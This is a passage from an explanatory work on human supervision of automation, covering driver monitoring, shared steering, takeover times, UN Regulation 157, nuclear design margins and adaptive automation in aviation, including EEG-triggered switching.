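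Tesla says Autopilot and FSD require a fully attentive driver. In 2023, it recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) covers crashes in the United States. The federal records are partly redacted, and a report that a system was on does not establish that it caused a crash or that the driver was inattentive.

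In Europe, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD under Regulation 171 in April 2026, after 18 months of work that included 1.6 million kilometres of driving on the continent. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch FSD on. By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. According to Popa, the assessment behind the approval is confidential at Tesla's request, so outside researchers can't check how well the driver monitoring performed. A quiz may correct false beliefs about the system, but the drivers in the Japanese simulator who heard about their system's limits reported as much mind-wandering as the others.

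In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA intervenes if it finds a defect. This resembles management by exception rather than management by consent, with the regulator as supervisor. This approach depends on NHTSA learning of problems, which is difficult when manufacturers themselves do not hear of some crashes for weeks.

### Keeping the driver steering

Driver monitoring is meant to restore attention after it has lapsed. The NTSB considers designing automation that keeps drivers involved a stronger approach. One way to do this is to have the driver and the automation share the steering.

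With shared control, the driver and the car both act on the steering wheel at once, whereas with traded control only one of them steers at a time. A driver using a shared system can feel the car pulling gently towards the middle of the lane, and can push against it to move over for a cyclist without switching the system off. Engineers call this haptic shared control because information passes between driver and car by touch. Carmakers more often use the term "cooperative steering", which can mean little more than that the system stays on when the driver makes a small correction.

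A simple model shows what happens when the car is wrong. Suppose the car pulls the wheel towards an angle *θc* and the driver towards an angle *θd*, each like a spring with stiffness *Kc* or *Kd*. The wheel settles where the two forces balance:

θ = (Kc·θc + Kd·θd) ÷ (Kc + Kd)

Suppose a bend requires 10 degrees of steering, but the car has missed it and holds the wheel straight. This is a silent failure.

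| Driver's grip | Steering angle reached, out of 10 degrees |
|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 0 |
| One third as stiff as the car's pull | 2.5 |
| As stiff as the car's pull | 5 |
| Four times as stiff | 8 |

In shared steering, a driver who is actively steering corrects part of the car's error before noticing it, and feels the wheel resist. This correction is lost if the driver only rests their hands on the wheel and lets it move, because they are no longer aiming for an angle of their own. With hands-free traded control, the driver feels nothing through the wheel. A weaker pull from the car makes its mistakes easier to correct, but also gives drivers less help with their own.

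Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) tested part of this trade-off in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* Thirty-two people drove a simulator without steering guidance, with continuous guidance at two strengths, and with two kinds of guidance that acted only when the car was more than half a metre from the lane centre. Towards the end of each guided drive, the guidance stopped without warning.

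All the forms of guidance prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closest to the middle of the lane, but people drove worse for a short time when it stopped. This did not happen with guidance that acted only when needed. Drivers had evidently come to depend on continuous help even with their hands on the wheel, so shared control does not eliminate the lumberjack effect, in which more automation makes failures harder to handle. The experiment did not include hands-free driving, so it does not show how much better these drivers coped than people who had stopped steering.

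Sharing control may also keep drivers' attention on the road. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), cited by the NTSB, found that lowering the force needed to override the steering made lane-keeping less precise but improved drivers' engagement. Drivers can feel the car wandering slightly, which discourages them from leaving everything to it. This trade-off conflicts with manufacturers' commercial interests, since a car that holds its lane perfectly is easier to sell.

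When IIHS surveyed owners of partially automated cars, those with cooperative steering were less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that might call for steering. One plausible reason is that drivers soon learn to leave the wheel alone if every small correction switches the system off and they have to turn it on again. But the owners were answering about imagined situations, and people who like to steer may choose different cars from people who do not.

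In another IIHS survey, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving. Steering design may contribute to these differences, but so may advertising and names like "Autopilot".

BlueCruise already allowed cooperative steering when the two Mach-Es crashed. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on it. The NTSB notes that sharing control improves driver engagement only in systems that require hands on the wheel, so carmakers cannot get this benefit from the hands-free driving they advertise.

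### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to a machine can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the machine. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator instead protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

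The idea fits some cases better than others. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about 15 seconds and a misleading display, so they had little control. The driver in San Antonio had a clear view of the Honda for 12 seconds and got a warning eight seconds before the crash. He could have braked, so it is reasonable to hold him partly responsible. But Ford had chosen a monitoring rule that classified him as attentive and a cruise control that did not respond to stationary cars at that speed. The NTSB named the driver's failure as the probable cause but addressed all six of its new recommendations to Ford and the government.

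Criminal law has tended to focus on the person in the driver's seat. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Civil courts can divide responsibility for a crash. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, especially because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control.

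In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

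## Taking back control in the time available

Whether it is fair to blame a driver for not intervening depends partly on how long an intervention takes. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do, and get their hands and feet to the controls. They then have to complete the manoeuvre and return to steady driving. All of this has to fit into the time budget, which runs from the first cue to the point when it is too late to intervene.

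Most published takeover times cover only part of this sequence. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) measure from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Other researchers measure only until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Drivers take about the same time to do this in different situations, perhaps because it is close to a reflex, so most of the variation in takeover time probably comes from understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

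The rest of the manoeuvre can take much longer. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, timed 38 drivers in a simulator from their first input until they cleared the hazard. With no other task to do, the drivers averaged about 15 seconds when a pedestrian had walked into the road and 8.6 seconds when a crashed or stopped car was blocking a lane. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a study on public roads in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover request to watch the road as much as they would when driving by hand.

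### Requests, visible hazards and silent failures

When the car asks the driver to take over, the driver only has to notice a sound, a light or a vibration to know that they must act. The request may not include a reason, and the driving examiners whom Bazilinskyy and colleagues observed often spent the first moments searching for one. One examiner asked, "What am I doing wrong?"

When a hazard is in plain view but the car issues no takeover request, the driver also has to judge whether the car will deal with it. Drivers misjudged this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, the test-track study by Victor and colleagues in which 21 of 76 drivers hit an object while looking at it. The object, a stationary car or a garbage bag, came into view when the vehicle in front left the lane, much as the Chevrolet in San Antonio revealed the Honda.

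Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes.

With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. It might be lower on a real road, where the danger is more obvious, because some of the drivers may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm on a test track.

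A silent failure may be even harder to spot if the only sign is a change in how the car drives. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, had a simulated Level 3 car start following the vehicle ahead too closely, with a gap of 3.5 seconds instead of at least seven. When the gap fell below five seconds, a message told the driver to brake in half of the drives, while in the rest the driver had to notice the problem unaided. Fifty drivers rated their trust at 4.7 out of 7 on average after drives with the message and 3.9 after drives without it. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated car fell from 74% to 28% over the session.

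The paper reports trust but not response times or collisions, so it can't show how much time the message saved. Each driver also met four failures after practising a takeover, and was probably not very surprised by the last one. In everyday driving, someone might use up most of the time budget before noticing a silent failure.

### How long drivers take to respond

The best-known figures for takeover time come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

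Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Age had no consistent effect. The spread of takeover times grew with the average, so conditions that slow the typical driver tend to slow the slowest drivers even more.

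Liang and colleagues compare these results with records from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. The manufacturers' test drivers were probably watching the road and expecting trouble, so the shorter time is weak evidence that simulators overstate how long drivers take.

In one experiment in the review, dense traffic raised young drivers' average time to take back control from 2.6 to 3.5 seconds, while a phone conversation changed it by less than 0.4 seconds. In another, adding a sound to a visual request saved a little under half a second. A car at 130 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time.

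Averages are a poor basis for setting a time budget because a minority of drivers take far longer than most. In a third experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If their times followed a right-skewed (lognormal) distribution, about one in 12 would have needed more than seven seconds. The drivers were in no hurry, so some might have been faster in an emergency. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that the meta-analysis used average times, although the drivers who crash are the outliers.

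Seven seconds is nevertheless a common time budget in experiments. In the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended budget is 6 seconds longer than the takeover time, which averages 2.65 seconds in the same studies. Drivers need the extra time to choose and carry out a manoeuvre after their first input.

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long the driver will need and add a suitable buffer. People take over more slowly when they have more time, which complicates the prediction. In one experiment, doubling the time available from 5 to 10 seconds raised the average takeover time from 2.05 to 2.60 seconds. But the increase used only about a tenth of the extra time, leaving the rest for the manoeuvre.

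They also think that results get worse again if the time budget is too long, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. There is less evidence for this. Nobody has yet measured results across the full range of time budgets, and in one study elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. If the driver can see why the car made an early request, the request may be inefficient without being dangerous.

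### Why a fast response may be a poor one

Suppose a driver at 130 km/h responds to a takeover request by braking as hard as possible, with another car one second behind. If both cars can brake equally hard, the driver behind has one second to react to avoid a collision. If the driver in front brakes half as hard, the driver behind has about three seconds. Checking the mirror before braking may therefore be worth the delay, if there is enough room ahead.

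Some researchers judge a takeover by how close the car came to hitting the obstacle, measured as the shortest time to collision. Hard braking improves this score even when it endangers the car behind. A fuller assessment has to cover how quickly the driver responded, how smoothly they handled the car, and how they experienced the takeover.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured all three. Fifty-seven people each completed nine takeovers on a simulated motorway, with three densities of traffic and memory tasks at three levels of difficulty. The car asked the driver to take over and change lanes seven seconds before it would have crashed. The experiment produced 466 usable takeovers.

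Drivers who were more alert before the request were quicker to look at the road and press the button for manual control. But alertness added little to predictions of how smoothly they drove once the researchers accounted for spare capacity, the difference between what drivers felt able to handle and what the situation demanded of them. Drivers with little spare capacity took longer to start steering or braking, and then steered, accelerated and braked more sharply, so even an alert driver may take over quickly and still swerve.

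Drivers were also poor judges of their own takeovers. Those who checked their mirrors only briefly and thought highly of their own skill tended to be more satisfied with their performance.

Traffic may partly explain the result for spare capacity. The statistical models did not include the number of nearby cars, and having more cars nearby would make a takeover feel more demanding and also force sharper manoeuvres. Drivers' ratings may partly reflect how many cars were nearby, in which case giving people more spare capacity would improve their driving less than the models suggest.

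### Stopping distance and sensor range

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres every second. The distance it needs to stop is

Stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second, so the braking alone takes

36.1² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 82 metres

On a wet road, with a deceleration of 5, it takes about 130 metres. Adding the distance covered before the driver brakes gives these totals:

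| Response time | Distance before braking | Total, dry road | Total, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 seconds (average in manufacturers' records) | 41 m | 123 m | 172 m |
| 2.72 seconds (average in the meta-analysis) | 98 m | 180 m | 229 m |
| 4.33 seconds (average for older drivers who had been reading) | 156 m | 238 m | 287 m |
| 7 seconds (a common time budget) | 253 m | 334 m | 383 m |

A good long-range car radar can detect a vehicle at roughly 250 metres. If the car prompts the driver to take over at that distance, the driver has 4.7 seconds to start braking on a dry road and 3.3 seconds on a wet one. The average driver would brake in time on either, but many who react more slowly would not. Real cars may detect stationary objects only at much shorter distances. The Ford in Philadelphia registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact.

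A time budget of seven seconds at this speed requires the car to recognise the problem 253 metres away. Fifteen seconds would require 542 metres, which is beyond the range of the sensors. A car can give that much notice of a motorway exit or roadworks on its map, but not of a stopped car that nobody has reported.

The car can give the driver more time by slowing down while it waits. If it brakes gently, losing 2 metres per second every second, it takes 9.3 seconds to cover 250 metres instead of 6.9. By then it has slowed to about 63 km/h, so a late response is also less dangerous.

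### What the car does if nobody responds

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation. It allows them only on roads that pedestrians and cyclists cannot use and where a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted their use to traffic jams. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, an amendment adopted in 2022 permits speeds up to 130 km/h, but only if the system can change lanes by itself during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the procedure for stopping when no driver takes over.

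When the system needs the driver, it proceeds as follows:

1. It issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. For an event it can foresee, it must do so early enough to stop the car beforehand if nobody responds.
2. It keeps driving while it waits, and makes the demand more insistent after at most four seconds.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, it starts the minimum-risk manoeuvre. It must normally wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand, but may act sooner after a severe fault.
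4. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second every second.

If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer to avoid it without waiting for the driver. It must also check for signs that the driver is available to take over, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not found at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and within another 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. Unlike the alert timers in Level 2 cars, these checks allow the driver to look away from the road.

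A car that waits ten seconds at 130 km/h for the driver to take over, then brakes at the limit of 4 m/s², travels about 524 metres before it stops. At 60 km/h, it travels about 200 metres. At high speed, the full sequence therefore suits events marked on the car's map, while a stopped car that appears within sensor range requires the system's own emergency braking.

Even at 60 km/h, the regulation does not rely on the driver responding quickly. It requires the system to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. A driver with the average response time of 2.72 seconds would travel 45 metres before braking and another 17 metres while stopping, so they would hit a stationary object first detected at 46 metres.

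This fallback protects against a driver who does not respond to a takeover request. It does not help if the car misses a hazard, because nothing then triggers a request or a stop. A car that stops in its lane can also become a hazard. The two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise began with vehicles standing in a motorway lane, and other drivers had to swerve round them. Slowing gradually with hazard lights on gives the traffic behind more notice, and a system that can change lanes may reach the hard shoulder, but neither is as safe as having the driver take over and carry on.

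### Confusion about who is driving

A driver may also fail to take over because they are mistaken about which mode the car is in, which researchers call mode confusion. For example, a driver who thinks the lane keeping system is still on after it has switched off will wait for a request to take over that never comes.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied transitions of this kind on Dutch roads with eight professional assessors, who train driving examiners. Each sat in the back of a converted Renault Espace, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead, while a hidden driver in front drove the car. A tablet changed colour to show whether the supposed system was off, available, on or issuing a takeover request. The assessors pressed two buttons on the wheel to switch modes while describing their thoughts aloud.

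The assessors sometimes had trouble with the modes even though they were concentrating on them. One pressed the buttons while the display was still changing, got no reaction, and resolved to wait a second next time. Another said he made a quick, almost unconscious check of whether he or the system was driving. The paper also cites a 2025 road study by Kim and colleagues in which drivers became confused about their role after switching from Level 3 to a lower level in the same car. The steering can feel the same at both levels, but the driver may look away from the road only at Level 3.

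Over nearly ten hours of driving, the assessors received 84 takeover requests, about one every seven minutes. They also took over 43 times without a request, often because the system was leaving large gaps or holding up traffic. Most kept watching the road and mirrors although they did not have to, in effect treating a Level 3 car as a Level 2 one. This may be less tiring than repeatedly leaving the driving task and returning to it.

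Ordinary drivers may not be so careful. One assessor attributed his alertness to his profession, and having to talk about the road probably kept all of them attentive. The experimenters also chose when to issue requests, sometimes at random, so the rate of requests does not predict how often a real car would need help. An experiment with eight people also cannot show how common mode confusion is, but it may help explain why customers might find such a system unrewarding. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that several manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, high hardware costs and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

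### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear engineers try not to depend on a quick human response. In Britain and Germany, they generally design a plant so that it needs no operator action for about 30 minutes after an upset. Automatic systems shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling while the operators work out what has happened. Some newer designs give operators much more time. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay safe for 72 hours after a serious accident without operator action.

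The rule makes early action unnecessary but does not prevent it. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps began supplying water automatically about two minutes into the accident. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to believe that the reactor's cooling system was too full, so they cut the flow within minutes, and the core partly melted. An operator who knows that no action is required for half an hour has less reason to act on a hurried diagnosis, but may still do so.

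A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 65 kilometres in half an hour, so no designer could give a driver that much warning of an obstacle. But the car only needs to reach a safe stop without help, which is the purpose of the minimum-risk manoeuvre. Applying the nuclear approach would mean designing the car to handle every urgent case this way and to ask the driver to take over only when there is plenty of time, or after the car has stopped.

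Dangers are harder to detect automatically on the road than in a reactor. Engineers can list most of the faults that would require a reactor to shut down, and detect them with several independent instruments. A car has to recognise obstacles it may never have encountered. Without reliable detection, a rule that the driver need not act for the first ten seconds would leave nobody responsible for avoiding an obstacle during that time. At Level 2, the driver remains responsible for such obstacles and often has only a few seconds to act.

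### Predicting whether a driver is ready

A car that could measure how ready the driver was to take over could alert them earlier or stop by itself sooner. Liang and colleagues' review lists the information it might use, including the traffic, the position of the driver's hands and feet, gaze direction, and signals such as heart rate. The evidence is strongest for the traffic and the driver's physical position. The review describes gaze as ready for use in one place and as still emerging in another. Wearable sensors are less practical because movement disturbs their readings.

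In the 2025 simulator study, a model that used only drivers' age, experience, driving style and similar characteristics predicted takeover time with an average error of 1.01 seconds. Adding measures of situation awareness and spare capacity reduced the average error to 0.88 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels about 32 metres. This error is about a third of a typical takeover time, so a car would still need a generous buffer to cover it.

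The study explains some of the differences between drivers, but a car could not have made even these predictions in advance. The most useful information was how capable drivers had felt and how demanding they had found the takeover, which they reported in a questionnaire afterwards. The eye-tracking data also included the takeover itself.

Azimi and colleagues' experiment suggests that readiness may also be difficult to define. Before each takeover, their 38 drivers held a conversation, did a memory exercise or had no other task. The researchers recorded the drivers' heart rhythm, skin conductance and brain activity, and asked them how demanding each drive was. The type of hazard strongly affected how people drove, while the other tasks had only small effects.

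Unexpectedly, drivers showed fewer spikes in skin conductance, normally a sign of arousal, when they had another task than when they had none. They also rated the drives with the memory exercise as less mentally demanding. Waiting for something to go wrong may be a strain in itself, and a task may ease it by giving drivers something else to focus on. Alternatively, drivers may have neglected the task and watched the road. In either case, a monitoring system that treated low arousal as a sign of unreadiness would have been wrong.

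The experiment is a limited guide to readiness because it compared average signals between conditions and did not test whether they could predict how a particular driver would respond. The simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second, too infrequently to time a fast response. The pedestrian also seems to have appeared before the crash in each condition, so practice may explain part of the difference between the hazards. The type of hazard mattered more than anything the drivers had been doing beforehand, and it could not have been predicted from the driver's state, however accurately that was measured.

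## Adaptive automation and the transfer of control

A takeover request moves control from the car to the driver once. Control can also pass back and forth throughout a task, so that people do more of the work when they have attention to spare and less when they are overloaded. This arrangement is called adaptive automation if the machine triggers the switches and adaptable automation if the person does.

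The American engineer William Rouse proposed adaptive automation for aircraft in the 1970s. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, quote his recollection that pilots' comments in 1974 and 1975 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found their comments positive but still conservative. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, reproduces the requirements Rouse set out in 1988. The machine should help more as the work gets harder, particularly when the person's performance would otherwise become unacceptable. It should also become simpler to interact with as demands rise. Rouse thought the machine would probably have to increase its help without being asked, because people who need help are already too busy to arrange it.

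Returning control to the operator may prevent complacency. If people check a machine less when it performs consistently, giving them the task back now and then should renew their attention to it, and might preserve the manual skill that Bainbridge expected to fade. A designer who also wants to relieve overload has to know which problem the operator has at a given moment, because giving a task to an overloaded pilot or taking one from a drowsy pilot would make things worse.

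### Four steps in a loop

Adaptive automation works as a control loop:

1. The system measures a trigger, such as the pilot's workload.
2. It compares the measurement with a threshold.
3. If the measurement has crossed the threshold, the system reassigns a function to the person or the machine.
4. It displays the new arrangement, and the loop starts again.

Vogl and colleagues tested Army aviators in a simulator that adjusts automation to their estimated workload. The aviator keeps a drifting circle on a target, manages fuel, responds to warning lights and retunes radios. Software estimates workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate rises above a red line, the software selects the task whose automation should relieve the aviator most. When it falls below a green line, the software selects a task to return to the aviator. Switches in the corner of the screen show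 the state of the automation.

An error at any step can undo the benefit. The trigger may have little to do with the pilot's state, or the software may take over the wrong task. If the pilot overlooks the display, the same mode confusion arises as in cars, but an adaptive system creates many more opportunities for it.

### What should trigger a change

Critical events are the simplest trigger for adaptive automation. An aircraft might automate all its defences when a hostile missile comes within a set range, whatever the pilot is doing. Parasuraman and colleagues describe three modes of the Navy's Aegis system. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares a missile when an event occurs, such as an enemy aircraft reaching a specified distance, but the operator presses the fire button. In fully automatic mode, the system defends the ship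 without waiting for an operator to act. The commander sets the rules before combat and keeps them few so that their effects are easier to foresee.

That predictability is valuable, but rules triggered by events don't account for the operator's fatigue or workload, so a rested crew with one target gets the same help as an exhausted crew with ten. The rules also cover only events that someone anticipated.

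A system can instead respond to changes in the operator's performance, such as rising steering error. Performance matters in itself, but the help arrives only after it has deteriorated. Skilled pilots may also hide their difficulty for a while by working harder or neglecting minor tasks. Performance is especially hard to measure in a supervisor, who may correctly do nothing for an hour.

Automation triggered by modelled workload does not have to wait for the operator to make mistakes. Vogl and colleagues calculated a workload score for all 192 possible combinations of their simulator's tasks, so the software could assess workload over the previous ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. The projection was possible because the scenario file already contained the events, and a real flight has no such file. Such a model also estimates the workload of a typical person. Parasuraman and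 colleagues point out that automation designed around an average pilot takes work away from a better one who could have coped. In combat, the enemy also tries to create situations that nobody has modelled.

Physiological signals can be recorded from an individual even when that person is pressing no buttons, but they are harder to interpret. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast in almost any task, but Parasuraman and colleagues note that a brain response of 15 microvolts cannot be interpreted without knowing how and when it was recorded. The system also has to identify the kind of load the person is under. A pilot with too much to look at may still have no trouble with spoken messages, so taking over the radio would help little. Vogl and colleagues used modelled workload because they considered it not yet feasible to base reliable switching decisions on raw physiological signals.

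Workload might be the wrong trigger for transferring control, even if it could be measured perfectly. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) argue for predicting how well someone would take over if the automation failed. In their air traffic control simulation, changes in workload did not predict how well people took over. A rise in trust above a person's own average predicted slower responses, but only among those whose trust was average or high to begin with. A system that hands back work only when workload is low would miss some of these people, since someone can be busy and still trust the automation too much.

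### Why one threshold causes rapid switching

Reassigning a task changes the workload that the system measures. Suppose workload is scored from 0 to 100 and automating one task lowers it by 20. The system automates that task whenever workload is above 60 and returns it to the operator whenever workload is below 60. An operator doing everything by hand has a workload of 70, so the system automates the task. Workload falls to 50, and at the next check the system returns the task. Workload rises to 70 again and the cycle repeats, even though outside conditions have not changed.

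This happens whenever the workload of doing everything by hand is between *θ* and *θ* + *R*, where *θ* is the threshold and *R* is the amount by which automation reduces workload. Here, that range is 60 to 80. Measuring workload more precisely would not help.

The remedy is to use a higher threshold, *H*, for turning automation on and a lower one, *L*, for turning it off. Just after the system takes the task, workload is about *H* − *R*. The task stays automated if this is still above *L*, so the designer needs

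H − L > R

Engineers call this gap hysteresis. Household thermostats use it too, so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every few seconds. The table shows an invented busy period, first with a single threshold of 60 and then with automation that turns on above 70 and off below 40.

| Check | Workload if the person did everything | One threshold: workload measured, then action | Two thresholds: workload measured, then action |
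|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55, none | 55, none |
| 2 | 65 | 65, automate | 65, none |
| 3 | 72 | 52, return | 72, automate |
| 4 | 72 | 72, automate | 52, none |
| 5 | 68 | 48, return | 48, none |
| 6 | 62 | 62, automate | 42, none |
| 7 | 58 | 38, return | 38, return |
| 8 | 52 | 52, none | 52, none |

The single threshold produces six changes of control and the pair produces two. In practice, the gap between the two paired thresholds also has to allow for random variation in the measurement.

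A wide gap between the thresholds also has disadvantages. An operator with a steady workload of 69 gets no help. After a peak, the system keeps the task until the operator's workload without automation would be below 60, so the operator spends longer out of the loop. Averaging the workload measurements also reduces switching, but it delays the response. After a sudden jump in workload, a 20-second moving average takes ten seconds to get halfway to the new level.

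Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that rapid cycling would harm performance because people need time to readjust to handling several tasks at once. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 people performed three cockpit tasks at the same time. They worked by hand for ten minutes, with one task automated for ten minutes, and then by hand for another ten, and repeated this sequence. Automating one task generally helped with the others, although the benefit shrank with practice. The researchers found no lasting loss when people returned to manual control. But these "short cycles" lasted ten minutes, so the results don't show what happens when control changes every few seconds.

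### Ten minutes of manual control

The best evidence that adaptive automation can reduce complacency comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). The experiment was much like the original complacency experiments, with an automatic routine monitoring the engine gauges while people did other tasks, but it ran for three 30-minute sessions.

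In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, then the automation resumed. The experimenters had fixed this schedule in advance, assuming, based on a model, that monitoring would have slipped by then. In another group, only people who had detected too few automation failures had to take over. The control groups left the gauges to the automation throughout.

All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures in the last 40 minutes of the experiment, so the improvement in monitoring outlasted the manual control. By contrast, the programmers who supervised an AI coding agent became vigilant after a visible failure, but their vigilance seemed to disappear after one correct result.

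Doing the task by hand may have helped in several ways. People saw what a malfunction looked like and practised responding, and they had to check the gauges regularly because nothing else was monitoring them. The control groups' routine was never interrupted, so part of the benefit could have come from the change of routine. The experiment also doesn't show how long the effect would last beyond 40 minutes.

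The fixed schedule improved monitoring without measuring individuals, so an employer could do the same with a timetable, much as Bainbridge suggested. A performance trigger would spare people who already monitor well, but only if the system can identify which failures they have missed, which was possible in the experiment because the experimenters had planted the failures.

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) asked whether the timing of automation or its level matters more. People performed a demanding control task while monitoring gauges, and the researchers varied how much of the control task the computer did and for what share of the time. The level of automation largely determined performance and situation awareness on the control task. The share of time under automation mainly affected how much work that task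 seemed to be and how well people monitored the gauges, which they did better when the control task was automated for longer.

The level of automation and its schedule interacted. A low level was best for the main task, but it did not give its best results with the longest automated periods. A designer therefore has to choose the level and the schedule together. Intermediate levels improved awareness without improving performance. Awareness was better when the computer helped with decisions than when it took over monitoring or carrying out actions.

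These results are compatible with those of the 1996 experiment. Kaber and Endsley automated one task and measured how well people did a second, and automation freed attention for the second. In the 1996 experiment, people monitored the automated task, and doing that task by hand drew their attention back to it.

### Switching by brain activity

NASA supported work on a system that uses electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity from the scalp, to decide who should have control. It calculates an engagement index from the strength of three frequency bands:

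Engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta waves are faster and tend to accompany alertness, while alpha and theta waves are slower. The engagement index based on these waves ranges from about 2 to 20. The system hands a task to the person when their engagement falls below its usual level and automates the task when engagement rises. Several earlier studies found that people steered better with this arrangement.

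Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested adaptive timing against an unusually strict control in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Forty students did a steering task, a fuel task and a monitoring task. For half of them, their EEG determined when the steering switched between manual and automatic. Each of the other students was "yoked" to one of the first group and received the same sequence of switches, regardless of their own brain activity. Both groups therefore had the same amount of automation and the same number of interruptions, so the first group should do better if adaptive timing helps.

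A second experiment tested another 40 students without EEG. Half could press a key to automate the steering for ten seconds, and each of the others was again yoked to one of them. The analysis covered 36 people in each experiment.

| What controlled the switching | Failures detected | Average fuel error | Correct answers about displays | Reported workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own EEG | 87% | 160 | 68% | 58.6 |
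| Another student's EEG | 77% | 146 | 61% | 63.3 |
| The student's own key | 89% | 183 | 64% | 73.5 |
| Another student's key | 82% | 128 | 71% | 60.5 |

None of the overall differences between the two EEG groups was statistically significant. With about 18 people in each group, this is weak evidence that timing makes no difference. If the true gap in failure detection were as large as the one observed, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Among people whose attitudes suggested they were prone to complacency, however, those whose own EEG controlled the switching knew more about the surrounding displays than those who were yoked. This result comes from one subgroup and one of several measures, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

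The design also left adaptive timing little chance to help. Automatic steering lasted ten seconds at a time on average, but the system calculated engagement over a 20-second window, so a driver's mental state may have changed by the time the system responded to it. Ten seconds is also hardly enough time to settle into another task.

Giving students the key had clearer effects. They reported more workload than those yoked to them and managed fuel significantly worse, with about 43% more error. Deciding when to ask for help evidently added to their work. Students who pressed the key most often also steered worst, although they may have pressed it more because they were struggling. The comparison favours machine control partly because each press gave only ten seconds of automation. Keeping automation on for half of a 15-minute session would have taken 45 presses, whereas an ordinary autopilot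 stays on until the pilot turns it off.

### Letting the person choose

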